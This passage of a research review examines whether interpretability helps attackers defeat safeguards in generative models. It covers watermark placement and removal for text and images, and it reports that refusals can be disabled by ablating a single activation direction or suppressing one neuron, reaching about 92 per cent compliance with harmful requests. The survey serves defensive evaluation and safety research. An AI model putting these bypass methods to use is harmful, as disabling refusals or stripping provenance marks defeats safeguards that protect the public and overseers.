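$$\text{retained} = S_{\text{probe}}(M_{\text{erased}}) - S_{\text{probe}}(M_{\text{never}})$$

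with the same probe, prompts and strength for both models. Kowalczuk and colleagues had a control of this sort when they ran their recovery test on images that the model had not memorized.

Training a large generator twice, once without any pictures of cats, would be expensive. Researchers could run a similar test more cheaply by saving a copy of an existing model and then fine-tuning the model to draw an invented character. They would then erase the character and run the probe on both the erased model and the saved copy. If the character appears equally often in both, the probe supplied it, but if it appears much more often in the erased model, some of what the model learned about the character survived. However, the network may store a character learned through brief fine-tuning differently from one learned from thousands of training pictures, so a result for invented characters would need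 at least one full-scale check.

Human judges should decide what counts as the character, and the researchers should fix the probe before they see any test pictures, as Shi and colleagues did in their later test on cats. It would also help to count how many retraining examples each model needs before it draws the character reliably. If an erased model needed as many as a model never trained on the character, erasure would protect about as well as filtering the training data, at least against retraining, and it would no longer matter in practice whether some trace of the concept remained.

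## Whether watermarks can be found and removed through model internals

A generator learns concepts from its training pictures, so traces of an erased concept may remain in parts of the network that nobody edited. A watermark is different because a developer chooses where to put it. Some developers put it in the model's weights, where a person with a copy of the model could try to find and change it. Others keep it outside the model, so studying the weights would not reveal it.

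### Where a watermark can sit

Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, distinguish two ways of marking an image during generation, rather than afterwards as Google's SynthID does. The first is to change the sampling process. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a ring pattern in the frequencies of the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and its detector runs the generation backwards to recover the noise and look for the ring. The second is to train the mark into the weights of the generator or its image decoder, so that every picture comes out marked without an extra step and the mark, unlike a change to the sampling process, stays with a model that anyone can download.

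In text, the best-known way to bias the choice of words uses a "green list". At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens pick out part of the vocabulary, and the system raises the scores of the tokens on that list before choosing one. As Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi explain in *OpenStamp* (2026), the new score of token $w$ is

$$\begin{cases} r_t(w) + \delta & \text{if } w \text{ is on the green list at step } t \\ r_t(w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

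where $r_t(w)$ is the model's own score and $\delta$ is the size of the boost.

### Counting green tokens

To detect this mark, someone with the key counts how many tokens are green. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are green and the list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a 200-token passage written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, then $z = 30/\sqrt{50} = 4.24$, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

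Suppose somebody rewrites the passage and 40 per cent of the tokens survive. The 80 surviving tokens are still green 65 per cent of the time, and the 120 new ones are green half the time, so the expected green count is 52 + 60 = 112, and $z = 12/\sqrt{50} = 1.70$. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 22 passages. A detector that may wrongly flag only 1 per cent of unmarked texts needs a score above 2.33, so it would usually miss the rewritten passage.

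If a share $s$ of the tokens survives rewriting, the expected score shrinks from $z$ to $sz$. The score also grows with the square root of the length, so a longer text can make up for the loss. At 40 per cent survival, the text would have to be $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as long, or 1,250 tokens, to reach 4.24 again. Rewriting can do more damage than this calculation suggests, because each green list depends on the tokens before it. A surviving token helps detection only if the tokens that determined its list survive too.

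*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the watermark on Anthropic's Claude language models as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several next words would do equally well, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark replaces this number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words, so it doesn't boost any fixed group of words. Readers see ordinary variation, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

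This method works only where the model can choose between several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry the watermark. The watermark is therefore weaker in factual passages and code, and it may be undetectable in a human text that Claude has only proofread.

### Why a sampled text mark has no place

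Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, compare the green list with Tree-Ring. An investigator with a Tree-Ring image can recover the starting noise and point to the ring. Nobody can point to the tokens that make up a green-list mark, because each token is plausible by itself and only the total number of green-list tokens is unusual.

They make the contrast exact with an "information profile". Let $S$ be a secret in the mark, such as which user produced the text, and $X_t$ the token at position $t$. The profile is

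$$\nu(t) = I(S; X_t \mid X_{<t})$$

which measures how much the token reveals about $S$ to someone who knows the keys and has read the earlier tokens. A green list spreads this information thinly over the whole text, while Tree-Ring concentrates it in a small part of the noise's frequency spectrum. Concentration has a price. If a mark occupies $m$ positions in a text of length $n$, and an investigator wants to recognise any surviving stretch of $w$ tokens, then $m \times w$ must be at least proportional to $n$. The reason is fairly intuitive, since a stretch that contains no marked position cannot be recognised. A mark that survives heavy cropping has to be nearly everywhere.

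The total of the profile determines how much text an investigator needs to identify a user. For marks that leave the model's distribution of texts intact, Li, Gao and colleagues prove that picking one of $N$ users takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\log N}{h}$$

tokens, where $h$ is the average unpredictability of a token. With a million users and an invented $h$ of 1 nat (a unit of information), that is about 14 tokens, plus some more to keep false accusations rare. The result assumes that nobody has edited the text, and they leave the edited case open. Claude's mark carries no information about users, so its detector has only the easier task of deciding whether Claude was involved.

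This analysis concerns where a mark sits in the output, not where it sits in the model. Adding a mark during sampling does not change the weights, and it changes the activations only because the earlier words differ. Someone could map every concept in the network and still not find the key, because the key is in a separate program.

Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, tested on two small language models a watermark that does use a model's internals. The method steers the model along a secret direction while it generates text. To detect the mark, it runs the text back through the unsteered model and applies a probe to the activations. The mark might survive paraphrasing if the direction stood for a meaning, such as formality or positive sentiment, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

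It mostly did not. The study measured how often the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After text from the Llama model was paraphrased sentence by sentence, a green-list mark scored 0.81 and the best steered mark scored 0.65, at similar fluency. A stronger paraphraser reduced these scores to 0.65 and 0.59. With that paraphraser, neither method did much better than guessing on the other model, Qwen.

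The controls bear more directly on localization. At one strong setting, a random direction scored 0.86 on Llama and 0.97 on Qwen, higher than formality on both. The detector was therefore picking up a general disturbance of the text and did not depend on the concept. Pletenev also probed layers throughout each model. Scores differed by at most about 0.05 between layers, and the steered layer never scored highest for any of the four directions on either model. So even a mark added at one known layer leaves a trace in the text that can be detected about equally well from every layer.

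These experiments used models of one to two billion parameters and steered them at a single layer, and larger models may behave differently. Pletenev also leaves open whether SLAM, a concurrent scheme that uses SAE features for grammatical structure, would do better.

### Marks written into the weights

A mark in the weights gives an attacker something to edit. Rebuffi and colleagues show how a developer can put one there. They first train a small network $W$ that hides a message $m$ in an image's latent $z$:

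$$z_w = z + \epsilon\, W(z, m)$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the mark. They then continue training the generator to produce the marked latent $z_w$ instead of $z$, so that it no longer needs $W$. Alternatively, they train the decoder to turn ordinary latents into marked images. Before this training, the latent watermark was up to 20 times faster to apply than one that works on pixels. A detector recovered an average of 95.2 per cent of its bits from edited images, compared with 97.8 per cent for the pixel watermark. When several kinds of editing were combined, the figures were 84.3 per cent for the latent watermark and 97.3 per cent for the pixel one.

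Such a mark is unlikely to resist deliberate removal. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker with the model's weights could remove an earlier mark of this type by training the model further, while keeping the pictures' visual quality. The attack did not use interpretability, and the mark's designers had already published which component carried it.

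For text, some developers train a model to imitate the output of a watermarked one, a process called distillation. Others edit the weights directly. GaussMark, which Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, adds secret random noise $\varepsilon$ to a chosen set of weights $\theta_r$. Its detection score for a text $x$ is

$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_{\theta_r} \log p_\theta(x)}{\sigma\, \lVert \nabla_{\theta_r} \log p_\theta(x) \rVert_2}$$

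where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the chosen weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, this direction tends to line up with the noise, and the score is high. The mark has an address in the network, but the address alone reveals little, because an attacker who knows which weights carry the noise still does not know the noise.

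*OpenStamp* has a still more definite location. Bakshi and colleagues add a matrix $\Delta W$ to the layer that converts the model's final vector $h_t$ into scores for the next token, which become

$$\tilde{v}_t = (U + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

with $U$ the original layer. They build $\Delta W$ so that the context selects a mixture of several green lists, and so that passages with similar meanings select similar mixtures. The detector then compares how likely the text is under the marked and the original model, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

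$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, *OpenStamp* detected at least 99 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked ones. On one set of texts, GaussMark detected 64 per cent from one model and 40 per cent from another. But *OpenStamp* works only while the developer keeps the original layer secret, since anyone with both versions could compare them and recover the mark, so it cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues publish the mark's location, and the secret is a set of numbers.

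### Durability after release

People who download open-weight models routinely change them, usually without thinking about watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues identify four common changes: storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, merging models by combining their weights, and fine-tuning. A watermark is durable if detectors can still find it after such changes. The researchers tested the existing methods and found that most survived some of the changes, but none was fully durable.

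Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, improved on this for one of the four. At each training step they blend the current weights $\theta$ with the original unmarked ones $\theta_0$,

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

with a random $\alpha$, and train so that the blend still writes marked text. With one common merging method, detection at a 1 per cent false-positive rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points over standard distillation, and by as much as 51. Before any merging, the two kinds of mark were about equally detectable, so the gain did not come from making the mark stronger.

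Fine-tuning can still severely weaken a watermark. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on German or on mathematics, and detection on the fine-tuned subject fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. On other subjects it fell to between 28 and 40 per cent. Merging two of these fine-tuned models partly restored the watermark when the developer had used the new training method.

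These figures suggest that interpretability could give only limited help to an attacker who is able to fine-tune the model. If ordinary fine-tuning hides the mark in 75 to 85 per cent of texts on some subjects, then by the earlier bound a map of the mark could add at most 15 to 25 percentage points. On other subjects the limit would be 28 to 40 points. Interpretability could add more against *OpenStamp*, because Bakshi and colleagues report that fine-tuning erases it less easily than earlier marks.

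### Removal from the output

Most attacks on image watermarks work on the finished picture. *MarkNull*, for instance, needs no information about the mark. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes another attack that needs only the image and succeeded more than half the time in tests.

Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, examine six recent attacks that differ in the access they need. Some need only the image, or the image and an unrelated generator. Two need the generator that made the image, so the researchers could test them only on images from one version of Stable Diffusion. These two attacks require white-box access, but they use the generator without any explanation of what its parts represent, so they don't depend on interpretability.

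Knowing which watermark a picture carries helps attackers remove it. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reports that in "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, attackers who knew the scheme but not its key removed watermarks more effectively than attackers who knew neither. This advantage comes from knowing the watermark's design, which anyone can read about if the scheme is published. Researchers would have to show separately that knowing the model's internals adds anything.

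### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

Removal tools also appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement of its text watermark in August 2026. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that many of them only deleted hidden characters or file metadata. Claude's text watermark uses neither, so those tools leave it intact. Nobody outside Anthropic could check claims that the tools worked, because the company had not released a detector.

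*Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the most popular tool had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August. Its developer said the first version took about five hours to build. By 19 August the developer had added rewriting, which does change the word choices, but the tool still came with no guarantee that the mark was gone. Anthropic says that light editing probably will not remove the mark completely and that replacing every word will. An attacker who can pay for a thorough rewrite therefore has a reliable method that requires no access to Claude's weights.

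Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic content so that others can identify it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reported that existing systems had until the end of the year to comply. Anthropic is one of around 190 signatories of a code of practice for meeting it. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but United Nations University notes that Anthropic has less to mark than Google, whose Gemini models also produce audio and video. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg distinguishes this duty, which falls on the provider, from the duties of businesses that use a model to publish content.

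In December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before the August date. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes how the model samples its words. Detection was in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, news organisations and independent researchers, and to some companies that must mark content themselves. The limited access makes it harder for attackers to test altered texts, but also keeps most people from checking suspicious ones.

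According to Li, Gao and colleagues, rules that require machine-readable marks are based on the assumption that a mark is an object somebody can extract. A statistical mark can meet a requirement to make AI text detectable if the text is long enough. Using one to meet a requirement to show which sentences in a mixed document came from the machine would be much harder.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

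An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so the removal itself must also be undetectable. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore call a removal successful only if the watermark detector no longer responds, the picture still closely resembles the original, and a forensic detector cannot tell that it went through a removal process. The same picture must meet all three conditions. If an attack removed the mark from half the pictures and preserved quality only in the other half, each rate would be 50 per cent, but no removal would be successful.

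They trained a separate forensic detector for each of the six attacks. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, each detector caught at least 99 per cent of the pictures altered by its attack. A single detector for all six caught 97.6 per cent. They then checked 150 pictures from each of five attacks against all three conditions, and one of the 750 passed.

They also let an attacker adapt to a fixed forensic detector. For one of the attacks, 99.97 per cent of the adapted pictures evaded it, but a newly trained detector separated them perfectly from clean images. A defender who keeps retraining may therefore be able to keep detecting attacks, at least those for which examples are available. The results do not show that a detector would recognise an attack it had never seen. The traces are also not inevitable, because Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, in an idealised model, a watermark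 can be removed without leaving any.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had less success with a wider test in *RemTraceNet*. They trained detectors for 23 kinds of processing, with 100 processed images for each, and tested them on ten watermark settings. At 1 per cent false positives, the detectors caught 83 to 88 per cent on average. Twelve of the 23 were basic image transformations also used in ordinary editing, so a positive result shows that somebody processed the image, but not that they meant to remove a watermark.

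A 1 per cent false-positive rate is also less reassuring on a large platform than in a test. Suppose that 1,000 of a million uploaded images have gone through a removal tool. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them would flag 990, along with about 9,990 ordinary images. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged images would have gone through the tool. A platform could use the detector to choose which images to examine further, but could not treat a flag as proof.

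Both studies looked at pictures processed after generation. An attacker who removes the watermark from a model's weights gets unmarked pictures directly from the generator, so there is no later processing for these detectors to recognise. The altered weights might leave other traces in the pictures, but neither study tested this. If they don't, removing the watermark by editing the model would be harder to detect than removing it by editing the picture, and a test that only checks for the watermark would miss this difference.

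### Measuring uplift from localization

None of these removal studies compared an attack guided by localization with an unguided attack that used the same resources. A useful test would start with an open-weight model whose watermark came from distillation, since that training can change weights throughout the network and nobody knows in advance which changes matter. An evaluator would then give four attackers equal resources. The first would edit only the components that a localization method picked out, the second would edit an equal number of random components, the third would fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, and the fourth would leave the model unchanged and process its output.

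The evaluator would score each attacker on whether the mark was gone, how much quality the output had lost and whether a forensic detector could recognise the result. The localized edit would have to beat the random edits to show that the location was real, and also beat fine-tuning and output processing to show that it gave the attacker uplift. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with smaller budgets, because fine-tuning might fail at a budget where the localized edit still worked.

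The budget for the localized attack must include the resources used to find the components, or the attack will look easier than it is. The evaluator should also repeat the test on a second model with a different key to see whether the same map of components works there. An attacker who could reuse the map on every model watermarked in the same way would need to make it only once, but one who needed a new map for each model might do better to fine-tune.

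## Whether filters and refusals rest on a few internal signals

A chatbot's refusals come from its own weights, so anyone who has those weights can search them for the components behind the refusals. An image generator's content filter is a separate program, so studying the generator reveals nothing about how the filter decides which pictures to block. A watermark may be built into a model's weights or added by a separate program.

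### Filters outside the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight generator can leave out its filter. This works every time and takes no extra work, so by the earlier formula the uplift from studying the filter is zero. A customer of a hosted service cannot see the filter and can learn about it only from which requests fail. In a narrow case between these two, a service might build its filter on a published classifier, and an attacker could then study a copy of that classifier on their own computer.

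The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 shows who does benefit from a look inside. Its code was public, but its developers had hidden the list of concepts it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it did. The filter uses CLIP to turn each finished picture into a vector $e$, and compares $e$ with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$. It blacks out the picture if

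$$\cos(e, c_k) > \tau_k \quad \text{for at least one } k$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way and $\tau_k$ is a threshold for each concept. The developers had published the vectors without the words behind them.

The researchers identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two approximately. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. Three further vectors represented children and made the filter stricter when a picture came close to one of them. No concept covered violence or gore, so the filter let such pictures through. It also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to catch. It wrongly blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead.

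The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because people building applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed another filter for violence. The concepts were also poorly hidden, since a plain list of them was in an unlinked public repository. Matching 17 stored vectors to words is much simpler than explaining a neural network, so this is interpretability only in a loose sense. But it revealed a gap to defenders, while attackers who ran the model themselves had no use for the information.

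### How training could concentrate refusal

Stable Diffusion itself does not refuse requests, so the evidence on refusal comes from language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a refusal through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but it declined this request because mixing the two gives off a toxic gas. It therefore had to work out that the combination was harmful before it could refuse.

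Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, the relatives of SAEs that also produced the graphs of FLUX. They found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacked software, that respond mostly to the kind of ordinary text a model reads in pretraining. These features feed into a more general group of features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request in a conversation and trigger the refusal. A dictionary trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many separate harms during pretraining and that later training connects them.

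Such wiring might produce a bottleneck because safety training rewards nearly the same polite apology for every kind of harm. If a model has learned to recognise 20 kinds, training could attach a separate response to each, but it is simpler to send all 20 signals through one gate. An attacker could then disable the refusals with one change, instead of having to find and disable 20 separate links.

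It is still unclear how few internal signals refusals depend on in practice. Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal depends on more than a single signal.

There is good evidence that some of the mechanisms behind refusal exist before safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post, Kissane and colleagues found that models with only pretraining already decline some harmful requests. A direction for refusal taken from the chat versions of two models also worked in their base versions. Kazemi and colleagues found that the neurons that control refusal in four Qwen models largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before any alignment training. If safety training mostly connects and strengthens existing parts,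 it may need to change little in the model, and a small change could be easy to undo.

Refusals for reasons other than harm seem to work differently. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it doesn't know. The features behind this answer are active by default in any conversation. Features for familiar names suppress them, which is why the model can answer the same question about Michael Jordan. A refusal on grounds of harm needs a trigger, so a finding about one kind of refusal may not hold for the other.

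### One direction or several

The idea that refusal has a simple internal control goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covered 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that affected refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because almost any large disturbance can stop a behaviour, but few will produce it.

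Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. Let $S(k)$ be the share of coherent answers that change as intended when the researcher controls $k$ directions at once. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

both when the researcher induces the behaviour and when they suppress it. In other words, extra directions help up to $t$ and then stop helping. Requiring coherent answers matters, because a model reduced to nonsense has also stopped refusing.

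On two models, with three and eight billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests came out as one-dimensional. Refusals in general contexts did not. When the researchers told a model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions failed to capture the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that several distinct directions controlled safety refusals about equally well, which sounds like a contradiction until one looks at the geometry. Suppose a model's tendency to decline rises along some unit vector $u$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations then changes that tendency by

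$$\alpha\,(v \cdot u)$$

so any direction $v$ that overlaps with $u$ will work if the push is strong enough. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of two nearly unrelated directions that both made a model open its answer with a refusal. One of them acted through a component only 0.16 times its length. On this simple picture, it would need about six times the push of a perfectly aligned direction. A researcher who finds a direction that works has therefore found a handle on refusal, and not necessarily the thing the model itself uses.

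*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found the same pattern over a wider range. Joad and colleagues compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often do decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect of making the model refuse more prompts of every kind. With most of the directions, strong steering led Gemma 2 9B to refuse nearly all harmful prompts and nearly all harmless ones. The style of refusal differed by direction. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about being a machine, while one taken from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

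Removing directions gave a less uniform result. Without the safety direction, 30 to 50 per cent of refusals remained for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Using SAEs, the researchers found a few features common to all 11 sets and many others found in only a few sets. The evidence that refusals depend on a few internal signals is therefore fairly strong for safety refusals in open models of moderate size, but much weaker for refusal as a whole.

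### Single neurons as gates and detectors

Kazemi and colleagues found the narrowest control so far, a single neuron. They studied seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and found that someone with the weights could suppress one neuron in each model and make the models comply with about 92 per cent of harmful requests on average.

A model can have more than one such neuron. In Qwen3-14B the researchers found three, and suppressing any one of them was enough to disable the safeguard. The three seem to depend on one another rather than serve as backups, so having several gives an attacker more ways to defeat the safeguard. If they were backups, suppressing one would change nothing, which is closer to how Phi-4 writes plus and minus signs. Some researchers are already trying to train models that spread safety behaviour across more of the network.

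The same neurons are also useful for detecting harmful requests. They respond to the request as a whole more than to alarming words, so the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active when somebody asks how to murder a person but not when somebody asks where to find a murder of crows. Kazemi and colleagues compared this neuron with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with eight billion parameters built to recognise unsafe content. They used XSTest, a test set that mixes harmful prompts with safe ones written to look harmful.

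| | Single neuron | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught (recall) | 0.950 | 0.834 |
| Flagged prompts that were harmful (precision) | 0.848 | 0.949 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Ranking of harmful above safe (AUROC) | 0.969 | 0.975 |

The neuron misses fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 but raises more false alarms. Judging by the figures, it wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the safe prompts, against about 4 per cent for Llama Guard 3. The first three rows favour the neuron because they use its best threshold, but the AUROC does not depend on a threshold and is almost the same for both. The neuron also takes far less extra computation, because the model computes its value anyway. Results were weaker on other models, with an AUROC of 0.906 for Qwen3-32B and 0.853 for the smallest Qwen.

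### Recognising harm and declining to help

A detector that relies on a model's refusal signal may fail when an attack stops the model from refusing. A signal for harmfulness would be safer to use if it were separate from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models have such a signal. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before it answered, they resembled those for other requests it had accepted.

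To check that these were two signals with different effects, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", so it now treated the request as dangerous. Steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though that direction makes a model decline requests.

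Zhao and colleagues then used the harm signal as a detector. On prompts that use persuasion to get past a model's refusals, it classified 75 per cent correctly with the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. The signal also stayed largely intact after malicious fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks through the prompt also hide the harm from the model, but the signal comes back while the model is writing the harmful answer. They propose training models to refuse whenever either signal appears.

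It is less clear that these signals track harm itself. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post about an open language model, reports that different categories of harm do not share one direction. It also warns that a detector can score well on prompts like those used to build it by picking up their wording. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), two small models treated 83 to 87 per cent of harmless biology questions as hazardous. Some models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms more often than questions about dangerous biology, so their refusals may depend more on whether a topic is illegal or notorious than on whether it could hurt people. A direction found by contrasting accepted and refused prompts would mix these up in the same way.

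### How much models differ

Steering doesn't work about equally well on all models, which suggests that they don't all have the same bottleneck. In the *Breaking Bad* audit, Agarwal and colleagues applied two steering methods to eight open-weight models and tested each on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | One method | The other method |
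|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 | 83 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57 | 82 |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1 | 67 |
| Phi4-14B | 55 | 0 |

Model size does not explain which models were vulnerable. The larger Llama was more vulnerable than the smaller one, but both methods worked on the smaller GPT-oss and failed on the larger one. Related models do not necessarily share a weakness either.

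The zeros for GPT-oss-120B mean that the researchers found no steering strength that worked. The model kept refusing under weaker steering and produced gibberish under stronger steering. Refusal may be more spread out in this model, or both methods may have picked poor directions. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because each of the two Phi models looked almost perfectly safe under one method and failed more than half the time under the other. An auditor using only one method would have passed one of them by mistake. The AI model Grok-4 both wrote the candidate test requests and judged the answers, so small differences in the table should not count for much.

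### Random steering as a control

None of these rates shows how much of the effect comes from knowing which internal direction to steer in. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026; first version September 2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a control that most earlier work lacked, steering models in random directions. The models refused every test request without steering, but random steering raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request.

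They then tried 1,000 features from an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. On one harmful request, with steering at the same strength and place, the features produced harmful answers only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions did. On a set of 100 requests, both produced harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time on average. The second comparison is less well controlled, because the researchers applied the features deeper in the model, where random steering has less effect.

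Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features led to a harmful answer on at least one request, and the most effective features had innocent descriptions, such as offering a list of options. This suggests that readable features do not give precise control. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, so a company could not find the risky ones by trying each on a few prompts. The problem also appeared on a commercial service that let customers steer a model by choosing labelled features, without access to its weights. Providers should therefore consider this risk before selling the ability to steer a model.

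But the experiment does not test whether locating refusal helps an attacker. Korznikov and colleagues sampled their features without regard to refusal, and the harmful ones turned out to be almost unrelated to a known refusal direction. The random directions were too. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and any fixed one is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random push moves them along the refusal direction by only about 1.6 per cent of the push's length. When a random push stops the model from refusing, the cause is therefore probably general disruption. Refusal appears to be fragile enough that such disruption sometimes breaks it.

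Testing whether refusal depends on particular components requires comparing components chosen for their link to refusal with random ones. Joad and colleagues made this comparison while trying to increase refusals rather than remove them. Steering with ten features chosen for refusal made models refuse far more often, while random sets of ten features had much weaker and less regular effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that three random directions changed nothing at moderate strength, although one partly broke down refusals when the added signal was much larger than the model's activations. Three directions are too few to detect successes as rare as those Korznikov and colleagues found, but they are enough to show that a random direction does not normally have as much effect as a chosen one.

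The closest available comparison of targeted and random interventions for suppressing refusal comes from two studies that used the same benchmark of 100 requests. Kazemi and colleagues averaged a success rate of about 92 per cent by intervening on one chosen neuron, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged 4.6 per cent with random steering on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures overstate the gap, because Kazemi and colleagues tuned their intervention to be as effective as possible. When Korznikov and colleagues also tuned the strength, random directions reached roughly 25 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B. The studies also used different judges and interventions. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, and most of it probably reflects knowing where to intervene.

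### A comparison that would separate the positions

These results partly support two views that seem opposed. Some components control refusal far better than random ones, which supports the view that interpretability shows attackers what to target. But some features have labels that don't indicate what steering with them will do, and two methods found nothing on one large model, which supports the view that the tools are too weak. The two sides disagree partly because they have different tools in mind. Evidence for the first view comes from components chosen for their effect on refusal, while evidence for the second comes largely from features chosen without regard to that effect.

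To decide how much the map itself is worth, an evaluator could intervene on the same model in four ways:

- on a component chosen because interpretability links it to refusal
- on a random component of the same kind
- on a readable component with an unrelated label
- on a component found by trial and error, with no interpretability but the same computing budget

Every test should use the same size of change and allow the same loss of general ability, and only coherent harmful answers should count. The evaluator could publish the rates without naming any component.

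Existing work most needs the trial-and-error arm. Comparing a carefully chosen neuron with the average random one is a little unfair, because an attacker who tries many random changes can keep the best. If trial and error worked as well for the same effort, refusal would still be located in particular components, but knowing which ones would help an attacker little. If the chosen component stayed well ahead even when little effort was allowed, the worry that interpretability helps attackers choose their targets would be justified for that model. If it barely beat the random component, as may happen on GPT-oss-120B, the sceptics would be right about that model and possibly only that one. Testing one or two models would not be enough, because results varied so much across the eight in *Breaking Bad*.

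All four arms leave out fine-tuning, which is open to almost anyone who can change a model's activations.

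## What interpretability adds to prompting and fine-tuning

An interpretability method adds to an attacker's capabilities only if it works better than fine-tuning or, on a closed service, prompting. The most thorough comparison of attack methods doesn't include interpretability, but it shows how effective fine-tuning and prompting are.

### Eleven attacks on one family of models

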